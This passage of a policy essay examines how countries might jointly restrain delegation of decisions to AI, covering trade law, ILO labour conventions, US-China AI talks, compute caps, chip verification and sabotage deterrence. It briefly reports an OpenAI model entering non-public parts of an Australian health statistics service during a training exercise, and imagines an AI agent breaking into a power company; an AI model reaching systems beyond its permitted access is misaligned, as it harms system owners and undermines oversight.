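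| Companies can't cheaply run a separate version for each market | Sometimes | Rarely |

The last row matters most for delegation. If a developer has to change its training data to satisfy the EU, making a second version for other markets may be expensive. An employer with offices in Lyon and Dallas can much more easily have a manager review dismissals in Lyon and let software decide them in Dallas.

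Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, examined the proposed AI Act and thought companies would probably offer some EU-compliant products worldwide, especially medical devices and some systems for managing workers. They expected less of this for credit scoring and government uses, whose markets are more regional. The requirements they considered most likely to spread include record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity, but not human oversight. A supplier that builds an override button into every copy of its software still can't make managers outside the EU use it.

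Siegmann and Anderljung also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act. But *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) finds this Brussels effect less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of these jurisdictions regulate the same subjects in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. For example, of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea do so by a property of the model itself. Governments seem to have borrowed Europe's topics, or drawn on the same international documents, without adopting its rules.

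### Taxing the use of AI

Governments could also tax AI where it is used. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, which companies already use for billing. At a rate of 10%, a provider that bills a customer €1 would pay €0.10 to the government of the customer's country. Moving its computers to a tax haven would not reduce the provider's tax.

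The tax would be hard to collect because models break up the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and some produce reasoning that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the counts, with standard rates for each type of model as a fallback. But they accept that neither method works reliably yet, so for now auditors would need inside access to the models. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers would avoid the tax unless governments tracked the chips.

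The bigger problem for restraint is that Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so that businesses could keep investing in AI. The tax would apply to a student's chatbot but not to an employer's system for replacing call-centre staff. This exemption protects exporters from untaxed foreign rivals, but it also leaves most delegation at work untaxed. Even if the tax covered businesses, it might raise money without doing much to keep people in charge. If AI does for €1 what a person does for €30, a 10% tax raises its cost to only €1.10.

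### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of measuring the AI in each product. A new international organisation would set minimum standards for AI and certify the countries that enforce them. Members would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. National regulators would still inspect their own companies, so governments should worry less about leaked secrets than they would with foreign inspectors.

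Certifying countries instead of firms also deals with the weakest of Bradford's conditions. A company can obey strict rules for its European customers and ignore them elsewhere, but a certified country would have to apply the standards to every developer on its territory. A simple test shows when a country would want to join for the sake of trade:

share of its AI sales that go to members × profit margin on those sales > cost of compliance as a share of all its AI sales

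If the profit margin is 20% and compliance costs 5% of sales, a country gains by joining once members buy more than a quarter of what it sells. Singapore or Israel might easily pass that threshold. The United States and China have huge markets of their own, and both also want AI for military reasons, which this calculation leaves out. Trager and colleagues exclude military AI from their plan because they expect agreement on it to be slower.

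The proposal makes it harder for members to ignore violations. To be certified, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. The penalties would then apply automatically unless its government acted to prevent them. But the whole arrangement could collapse if a large member left.

Trager and colleagues point to similar systems in aviation, shipping and finance. The share of countries complying with international standards against money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they acknowledge it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell. Aviation had fewer accidents in 2019 than in 1944 even though vastly more people flew, but better aircraft must explain much of the drop. These cases show that countries will change their laws to keep market access, which is the part of the plan that most needed support.

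Tracing AI through supply chains may be the plan's weakest point. Once most factories and offices use AI, almost any import could have been made using an uncertified system. The EU buys more than €500 billion worth of goods a year from China, and it would be unlikely to block all of them because Chinese design offices use uncertified AI. Members could realistically apply the rule to AI models and services, and perhaps to a few products such as medical devices. The standards would also be a minimum that many governments could accept, probably about dangerous models, so they would do little for a country that wants human teachers or judges.

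### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization rules generally forbid countries from treating similar products differently because of where they come from. A rule is especially open to challenge if it targets how foreigners made a product when the product itself is the same. The WTO allows exceptions for measures to protect life, health, public morals and national security. Trager and colleagues think the trade restrictions they propose would probably qualify if they reduced risk effectively and followed international standards.

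In the best-known precedent, India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country could make access to its market depend on how foreigners caught shrimp, but it ruled against the United States for applying the law unfairly. American officials had demanded essentially the same programme everywhere, and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the four that complained. They had also turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets only because it came from an uncertified country. The United States then accepted other programmes that were equally effective and tried to negotiate an agreement, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised policy.

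The shrimp rulings help a country that restrains AI, within limits. The country would have to accept different safeguards that worked equally well, and offer to negotiate before it closed its market. Certifying only countries could be a legal risk, because a careful developer in an uncertified country might need some way to qualify on its own. The sea turtles in the shrimp dispute migrated through American waters, which gave the United States a stake in their survival. Harm from an AI accident could also cross borders, but the harm from an algorithm that disciplines drivers in another country stays there. In such a case, a government might cite public morals instead, as the EU did to defend its ban on seal products. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that defence in principle, although it faulted the way the EU applied its exceptions.

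For trade in services, a country's duties depend partly on which industries it has agreed to open, and similar exceptions apply. When Antigua challenged American restrictions on online gambling, the Appellate Body accepted in 2005 that they protected public morals. But it objected that American law seemed to let domestic companies, but not foreign ones, take remote bets on horse races. A requirement for human review that applies to both local and foreign AI suppliers should therefore be much easier to defend than a charge on foreign AI alone.

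### American retaliation

WTO law constrains governments less than it used to. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. A government that regulates American AI companies has more reason to fear American tariffs than a WTO ruling.

In June 2025 Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. When the EU fined Google €2.95 billion the next month under its competition law, he threatened a trade investigation. In December his trade office warned that it might restrict European service companies, naming SAP and Spotify among others. The US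 Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind many of his tariffs did not authorise them, but other American laws still allow tariffs against foreign practices the government finds unfair.

The EU kept its main digital laws despite these threats. It agreed to delay parts of the AI Act, but for its own reasons. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States and the EU about a fifth, which probably explains much of the difference. Irwin and colleagues draw a similar lesson from earlier American threats over digital taxes, and suggest that groups of countries introduce a token tax together.

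Retaliation can also turn domestic industries against a rule that barely affects them. If the United States responded to European limits on hiring software with a tariff on European cars, German carmakers would have a strong reason to lobby against the limits, even though having a person review each job application costs them almost nothing.

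## What international labour standards show about coordination

While American tariff threats push other countries to weaken their rules, governments have spent more than a century trying to keep one another's labour standards high. They do this mainly through the International Labour Organization (ILO), which the Treaty of Versailles created in 1919 and which now has 187 member states. The reason, according to the preamble to the ILO constitution, is that when one country treats its workers badly, reform becomes harder for others that want to improve conditions.

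Suppose a cotton mill cuts the working week from 54 hours to 48 without cutting weekly pay. Each hour of labour then costs 12.5% more. If wages are 40% of the mill's costs and nobody works faster, its cloth costs 5% more to make, and a foreign mill that still works 54 hours can undercut it. A tram company could make the same cut without losing passengers to foreign competitors. The mill would also avoid the extra cost if its workers, being better rested, produced 12.5% more per hour. The preamble's reasoning is therefore strongest for exported goods whose output depends closely on hours worked.

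### How the ILO works

Each ILO member state sends four delegates to a yearly conference: two from the government, one from the employers and one from the workers. They vote as individuals, so a union delegate can vote for a treaty that her own government opposes. A treaty, which the ILO calls a convention, needs two-thirds of the votes. Governments must then put it before their parliament or another competent authority, but they don't have to ratify it, and it binds only those that do.

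A state that ratifies an ILO convention has to report regularly on its law and practice. Unions and employers, who know what happens in workplaces, can add comments. A committee of independent legal experts reads the reports and publishes its criticisms, and each year the ILO's conference questions about two dozen governments in public. The ILO can't fine anyone or impose a tariff.

Ratifying an international labour convention slows a government that wants to repeal protections to stay competitive. Under recent conventions, a state can leave only during a one-year window that opens every ten years. Between windows, a government worried about a foreign rival has to wait or openly break the treaty.

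### The Hours Convention

The first convention the conference adopted, ILO's *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919* (1919), limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week. It came into force in June 1921. Four states ratified it only on condition that others did the same. Hansard (1938), the official record of the British Parliament, lists their conditions:

| State | Who had to ratify first |
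|---|---|
| Austria | The main industrial states of Europe that belonged to the ILO, and neighbours that traded with Austria |
| France | Germany and Britain |
| Italy | Germany, Belgium, France, Britain and Switzerland |
| Latvia | Any three of the chief industrial states |

France's conditional promise never took effect, because neither Britain nor Germany ratified the convention. Such a promise looks like a good solution to an assurance game, since France risked nothing by agreeing to be bound only once its two main rivals were. Belgium ratified without conditions in 1926, so if Britain and Germany had followed, France would have been bound and Italy would have been waiting only for Switzerland. By 1938 the convention had 18 unconditional ratifications, but few came from major industrial powers.

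Britain's refusal is odd, because all its delegates in Washington had supported the text. Tom Shaw, a Labour politician who had chaired the conference's commission on hours, described what happened in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1929). By his account, the government first objected that an agreement on railway workers' hours might not fit the convention. In 1926 the labour ministers of Britain, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy met in London and agreed on how to interpret the text. Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, had promised to ratify if they agreed, though not "until we are convinced that we all mean the same thing". The next year the British employers' confederation published a pamphlet against the convention, and the government began asking for a revision instead of ratifying.

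Shaw blamed the employers, but he was speaking for the opposition. The government replied that the ministers had agreed on a text in London, but that the British minister had expressed considerable doubt at the time (Hansard, 1928).

Fear of foreign competition doesn't easily explain the refusal. In an earlier debate (Hansard, 1928), Shaw pointed out that before 1914 British workers had shorter hours than workers anywhere else in Europe. A common limit would have cost Britain's competitors more than it cost Britain, where 10 to 12 million people already worked a 48-hour week. But some British politicians doubted that other countries would enforce the limit as strictly as Britain. Shaw called this doubt an insult to Britain's neighbours, and said that France had offered to change its law and to answer complaints before the League of Nations.

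Conditional promises protect a country from being the only one to restrain itself, but they don't give anyone a reason to go first. They also give a veto to every state they name. If five states each have an independent 80% chance of ratifying, there is a 33% chance that all five ratify and a 94% chance that at least three do. Latvia's condition was therefore much better designed than Italy's. In practice the decisions weren't independent, and even Latvia was still waiting in 1938. The British minister of labour acknowledged in Hansard's *Washington Hours Convention* that some governments had said other countries' inaction affected their own attitude.

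The eight-hour day spread anyway. Hansard's *International Labour Conventions* lists eight-hour laws of varying scope that France, Germany, Switzerland, Sweden, Norway, Poland and other countries passed after the 1918 Armistice. Most of these countries had not ratified the convention. Strong unions and governments' fear of revolution led much of Europe to adopt similar limits within a few years. Some countries later weakened their limits. Germany allowed longer hours again from 1923, during a currency collapse, and Italy did so from 1926. A treaty that included all the industrial powers might have made that harder, but it would also have had to survive the Depression and the dictatorships.

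### Whether countries raced to the bottom

World trade grew quickly in the decades before 1914, when there was no ILO to stop countries from undercutting one another. *Riding the Wave of Trade* (Huberman and Meissner, 2010) studies how labour laws spread in that period. It compares pairs of countries year by year and finds that, in the European core, a country was more likely to adopt a law if its trading partner already had it. Countries there sold each other similar but distinct manufactured goods, and access to a partner's market gave them a reason to match its rules. The pressure was weak in the Americas and Australasia, whose exports were less specialised.

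A 1904 treaty between France and Italy shows how such a bargain could work. Italy promised better factory inspection and shorter hours for women, and in return Italians working in France got access to French social insurance. Each government could give the other something it wanted, whereas the Hours Convention offered Britain no comparable benefit.

*Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) covers 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Countries that exported to places with strong legal protection for unions tended to have stronger labour laws themselves, a version of the California effect. The link was weaker for labour rights in practice.

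Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?*, used data on 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 and found that a country's score for labour rights moved with a weighted average of other countries' scores, so a cut in standards elsewhere went with a cut at home. The effect was clearer in enforcement than in the text of laws, and competition was strongest among countries whose standards were already low. This correlation could equally mean that countries follow one another upwards. They interpret it as a race to the bottom partly because labour rights were mostly getting worse in those years.

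The two findings are consistent if governments treat laws and enforcement differently. A foreign buyer or trade official can read a statute, so a country that wants to keep its customers has a reason to pass a good one. Outsiders are much less likely to notice if the country then sends fewer inspectors to its factories. A law requiring a person to review an AI system's decisions would be easy to weaken in this way, because inspectors could stop checking whether reviewers had enough time.

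### What ratification changes

Researchers can't learn much from simply comparing countries that ratify conventions with those that don't, because governments tend to ratify conventions they already comply with. Shaw told Parliament in 1928 that Britain had never ratified a convention that required it to change its law. If that was right, British workers would have looked well protected under every convention Britain had ratified, even though ratification had not added to their protection.

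Studies of ratification reach different results on different subjects. Strang and Chang (1993), in *The International Labor Organization and the Welfare State*, linked ratification of social security conventions to higher welfare spending in industrialised countries between 1960 and 1980. Boockmann (2010) found no convincing evidence that the ILO's minimum-age conventions affected child labour or school attendance. Peksen and Blanton (2017) argued that ratifying ILO conventions can accompany worse treatment of workers, because a government may sign to win approval without intending to comply.

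Edmonds and Shrestha (2012) tested minimum-age laws with household data from 59 mostly poor countries. If employers obeyed these laws, paid work should jump at the age when it becomes legal. Instead, it rose smoothly with age. But many working children help on family farms or in small local businesses, where foreign competition matters little and inspectors rarely go. Weak enforcement can make a labour standard ineffective even when there is no race to the bottom.

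### Cases with stronger incentives

Before the ILO existed, a few governments had agreed on a labour standard that was much easier to enforce than limits on working hours. *The League and Labour* describes a 1906 conference in Berne that produced two treaties, one of which banned the manufacture, import and sale of matches made with white phosphorus. The chemical destroyed the jawbones of people who worked with it. Because the ban covered imports, a country that stayed out of the treaty lost customers. Inspectors could find phosphorus by testing a match, and factories had a safer substitute. Testing a piece of cloth can't show how many hours people worked to make it, and most uses of AI in making goods would also be undetectable in the product.

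Cambodia's clothing industry had a direct financial incentive to meet labour standards. In the late 1990s the United States still limited clothing imports with quotas. In a 1999 agreement, it offered to raise Cambodia's quotas by up to 14% a year, later 18%, if the industry substantially complied with Cambodian labour law and core ILO standards. The ILO inspected the factories and published its findings.

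The bonus went to the whole country, so the factories faced a prisoner's dilemma. Each gained if the others complied, but saved money by not complying itself. The Cambodian government solved this by letting factories export to the United States under the quotas only if they accepted inspection. A national government could impose this condition on its own firms, but the ILO has no similar power over its members.

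Conditions improved while the industry was growing fast, so we can't credit inspections with all of the improvement. The bonus ended in 2005, when the quotas were abolished worldwide. *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* (Ang, Brown and colleagues, 2012) found that compliance didn't fall back to its earlier level after the ILO also stopped naming factories that broke the rules, and that factories selling to brands with a reputation to protect complied more. Union rights fared worse, and in 2020 the EU withdrew some of Cambodia's tariff preferences over labour and political rights.

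Myanmar is the best-known case of the ILO punishing a member. An ILO inquiry found in 1998 that the country's military rulers used forced labour widely. In 2000 the ILO invoked, for the first time, Article 33 of its constitution, which lets its conference recommend action against a member that ignores an inquiry. It asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with Myanmar. The regime accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and a complaints procedure in 2007. The ILO lifted its measures in 2012 and 2013, after the generals had begun to share power, though Western sanctions and domestic politics probably contributed at least as much to the change as the ILO did. Abuses grew again after the 2021 coup. The ILO invoked Article 33 against Belarus in 2023 and against Myanmar for a second time in 2025.

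The ILO has never used Article 33 against a major power. Cambodia and Myanmar were poor, and the United States could offer Cambodia access to a market it badly needed. Trager and colleagues' certification plan relies on the same kind of incentive, and would be weakest against the countries that lead in AI.

### The 2026 convention on platform work

In June 2026 the ILO adopted its first binding rules on automated decisions at work. They are part of Convention No. 193, which covers digital labour platforms, such as taxi and food delivery apps and websites that hand out online tasks. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

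The text, in ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), gives platform workers three protections against automated systems:

- Before hiring workers, a platform must tell them that it uses such systems to monitor or evaluate them or to make decisions about their work, and how far this affects their conditions.
- Workers can ask for a written explanation of any significant decision that harms their working arrangements or access to work.
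- They can ask for a review if a system withholds their pay, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their contract.

Governments must ensure "appropriate human involvement" in the explanations and reviews. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that this has to mean a person who can consider the worker's side and reverse the decision, since running the same data through the same system again would not be a review. De Stefano, a law professor, assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. Platforms may prefer a looser reading, which the wording allows. The employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated the clause behind closed doors, so there is little record of what they meant by it. MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, a briefing from a law firm that represents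 employers, report that the rules on automated management were heavily contested.

Even on De Stefano's reading, the convention restrains delegation to AI only a little. Software may still make every decision, and a person has to review one only if the worker asks. A driver who suddenly gets fewer trips has a right to an explanation, but has a right to a review only if a court treats the change as a kind of suspension. Governments may also exempt limited categories of platforms or workers. The convention doesn't cover ordinary employers that use the same software, so even if Canada ratified it, Toronto's school bus drivers would still depend on their union contract. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* discusses this gap.

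No country appears to have ratified the convention yet. It comes into force 12 months after the second ratification, so it can't take effect before June 2027. In September 2026 unions in Mauritius were still pressing their labour minister to ratify it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. A bill in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies calls for the country to consider ratification, although the Argentine government abstained in the Geneva vote.

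Several of the most important governments did not vote in favour. RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes cooperatives, lists the United States and New Zealand as voting against and 11 governments as abstaining, including Germany, Britain, India and Russia. Many of the largest platforms are based in the United States, and India supplies much of the world's online labour.

Their absence matters more for some kinds of platform work than for others. A passenger in Nairobi can't hire a driver in Delhi, so Kenya could ratify alone and lose almost nothing. But a company that needs people to label images can send the task to whichever country is cheapest. An explanation and an occasional review would add little to its costs, but the old concern in the preamble applies to stricter rules, such as a minimum wage for online tasks. Under the convention, the law of the country where the work takes place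 should also only "preferably" govern the worker's terms. De Stefano fears that a platform could name a distant country's law and courts in its contracts, which would make a small claim too expensive to pursue.

The EU's 2024 directive on platform work goes further. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, whether or not the worker complains. PwC's *La Organización Internacional del Trabajo contribuye al avance del derecho algorítmico* (2026) notes that the directive also binds every EU member, while the convention binds only the states that ratify it. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the European Commission can take those that don't to court and ask for fines. A courier in Berlin should therefore have stronger protection than the convention offers, even though Germany abstained in the vote on the convention.

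## Whether rival states can agree on limits to AI

The United States voted against the ILO's rules on automated decisions at work, but in 2026 it began talking directly to China about AI. So far the two countries have agreed to exchange views and to warn each other about accidents. Neither has promised to develop less AI or to keep people in charge of any civilian decision.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

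At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Officials held the first session in September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. His proposal left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

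Xi visited Washington later that week. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither step commits them to slowing AI development or limiting its use.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack, and a quick warning could stop China from retaliating. But the governments haven't said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article reports that an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during a training exercise in June. The governments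 haven't said publicly whether a similar break-in in China would require a warning.

The next exchange was due by November, but on 17 November the governments still hadn't announced a date. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later at an hour-long meeting in Shenzhen, but it isn't clear whether officials also met separately. Trump told NBC that both sides favoured minimum guardrails but hadn't defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's request for coordination on safety risks but no new agreement on AI.

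Bessent described a more substantial result the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as Lawder and Chiacu reported. Xinhua doesn't mention this, whereas both governments published Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is also loose, because a general could approve an operation once and then let software choose thousands of targets.

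Trump and Xi publicly disagree about global limits on AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi wants shared rules and technical standards (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). Xi may be sincere, but common limits would also suit a country that is behind, because they would bind the country that is ahead first. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

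### Other agreements on AI

Several wider agreements already exist, but none limits how capable an AI system a country may build.

| Agreement | Who has to comply | What they promise | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and channel (2026) | The two governments, by political promise only | To discuss AI and report incidents | None |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States that ratify it | To keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National oversight bodies, and reports to a conference of the member states |
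| UN scientific panel and global dialogue (2025) | Nobody | Experts summarise the evidence and governments discuss it | None |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU, by political promise only | To cooperate in identifying the risks of advanced AI | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first, voluntarily | To set limits on acceptable risk and not develop models that would exceed them | Publicity |

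The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its AI convention comes closest to governing the delegation of decisions to AI. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must get enough information to challenge decisions made using it, and each state that joins must consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. But the convention excludes national defence, doesn't require states to apply it to national security, and lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. It therefore mainly covers courts, policing and welfare offices, where a country loses little by acting alone. The United States signed in 2024 but isn't bound unless it ratifies. China took no part in the negotiations.

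The UN panel on AI has 40 experts and is not allowed to study military uses or prescribe policy. The United States voted against appointing them. The panel's reports could still make a treaty more likely if they brought governments' views of the danger closer together.

Only the Seoul commitments include a promise not to build something, but each company sets its own limit on risk and can change it under pressure from a competitor.

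### Capping the largest training runs

Most proposals for a binding treaty would limit the computing power a developer may use to train one model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the strictest. Under its terms, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Any group of more than 16 advanced chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

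The size of a training run is easy to estimate:

operations = number of chips × operations per second for each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 chips, and one of 10²⁴ operations would take about 320. Sixteen chips would need almost five years to complete the smaller run, so a treaty could leave groups of chips that small unregulated.

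The strongest objection is that developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed to a sixth every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two and a half years, and the cap would no longer prevent it. Governments could lower the cap in response, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient methods. Such a restriction might work for a while, since few people can do this research at the frontier. But inspectors would have to monitor research as well as hardware, and a democracy would find it much harder to ban a line of research than a data centre.

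### Checking chips and data centres

A government that distrusts its rival needs some way to check that the rival is obeying. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model, proposes one:

1. Each advanced chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a full account of each large training run.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and check their records against that account.

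Inspectors wouldn't have to look at many chips. The chance of catching a secret run is

1 − (1 − share of chips used in the run)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of chips they inspect. If a country has a million chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them, a sample of 100 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that every chip involved saved a record and that nobody tampered with it.

The method fails if a government hides undeclared chips. Large sites are hard to hide. A data centre with 32,000 H100s would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes, and satellites can detect its cooling equipment and power lines. But 320 chips would fit in an ordinary office building. A lower cap would stay effective for longer as training methods improve, but it would be much harder to verify.

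Inspectors could also count chips at the factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. A treaty would therefore need the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands as well as the United States and China, and China doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state. China is also building its own chip industry, which Bessent told CNBC was probably many years behind. As Chinese factories catch up, inspectors will need access to them too. The American proposal for incident alerts kept chips out of the discussion, but a treaty on training would have to focus on them.

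The Cold War shows that rival states can agree to limit what they can count, even if they don't trust each other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, because each could verify the freeze by counting the other's silos and submarines from satellites. They didn't limit warheads, which satellites couldn't see, and both sides then put more warheads on each missile.

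Checking compliance with limits on AI would take more intrusive tools than satellites. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually combine these to check rules on large-scale AI, but many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. A treaty in 2027 would probably have to start with declared sites and human inspectors.

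### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could give that rival complete dominance. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and think it already exists to some extent.

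A state could begin by spying on a rival's AI project and then secretly corrupt its training data or damage its chips. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre with cyberweapons or, as a last resort, missiles. Since each government knows its rivals could do this, none should think a bid for dominance is worth making. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to say clearly what would provoke an attack, and to build data centres away from cities.

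The main difficulty is that nobody may recognise a bid for dominance in time, an objection Jason Ross Arnold makes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A training run that could give one country dominance might look much like one for an ordinary commercial model, whereas a nuclear missile launch is unmistakable.

False alarms would make the problem worse. Suppose one in 20 large training runs is a bid for dominance, and a rival's spies identify nine in ten of those bids but also mistake one in ten ordinary runs for a bid. Out of 200 runs, they would flag 9 real bids and 19 ordinary runs. If the rival sabotaged all 28, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit ordinary runs, and any of those attacks could start a wider conflict.

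Supporters can reply that the first acts of sabotage would be mild. A corrupted file might set a company back a few weeks, which is far less serious than launching a missile at a false alarm. Fear of sabotage would also give governments a reason to let inspectors in, since a project open to inspection is less likely to be attacked by mistake. This is a good argument for using the threat to encourage verification, but a weaker one for using it instead of verification, because the victim of a mild attack can't know whether a worse one will follow. The threat would also deter less if the decisive advance came from a clever method, which researchers can copy and store in many places, than if it depended on one enormous site.

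Sabotage would be an odd form of restraint for a democracy, because intelligence agencies would decide in secret which projects to stop, often in another country, and voters might learn about it only after something went wrong. Sabotage also would not limit everyday delegation to AI, since no government would attack another over how much AI its courts or bus companies used.

### Why delegation is harder to verify than training

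Limits on delegating decisions to AI would be harder to check than limits on frontier training, which takes place in a small number of large data centres that belong to a few companies. Delegation can happen wherever AI is used. The EU alone has more than 30 million businesses, and a team that visited 100 every working day would need about 1,200 years to see them all. Inspectors would also have to find out whether a manager had considered each dismissal or merely approved what the software suggested. Few governments would let a rival's inspectors do this in their ministries and courts.

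Inspecting data centres would only partly solve the problem. Many employers use AI through large cloud companies, so inspectors could check which models those companies run and how much computing their customers buy. They might also check that a provider refused to serve certain kinds of customer. But a request to summarise 50 personnel files looks the same whether a manager reads the summary carefully or fires the bottom five employees without thinking. Employers could also run smaller models on their own computers, which a treaty on large data centres would not cover.

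When rivals can verify only part of an activity, a treaty may limit that part while the rest continues, as happened with nuclear testing. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them fairly easily. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The treaty kept a lot of radioactive fallout out of the air, but each superpower carried out more than half of its tests after signing it, nearly all of them underground. France and China didn't join and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. Even so, the ban achieved much of its purpose, because the two countries with the largest testing programmes had signed.

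A cap on training could also slow delegation indirectly. Employers would have to wait longer for systems that could do a lawyer's or an engineer's whole job. If the cap bound every leading country, it would also keep the growth gap smaller between countries that delegate heavily and those that don't, so parliaments would feel less pressure to drop their own limits. But existing models would stay in use, and firms would keep finding new work for them. A school system could replace half its teachers with an AI tutor trained years before the treaty without violating the agreement.

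Verification matters most for limits on AI in export industries and the armed forces. A city like New York can limit AI in its own schools without checking on schools elsewhere. But a government can show a foreign inspector a drone that waits for an operator's approval before it fires, then remove that requirement overnight with a software update. Trump and Xi could sign the pledge Bessent described, but neither could reliably tell whether the other was keeping it.
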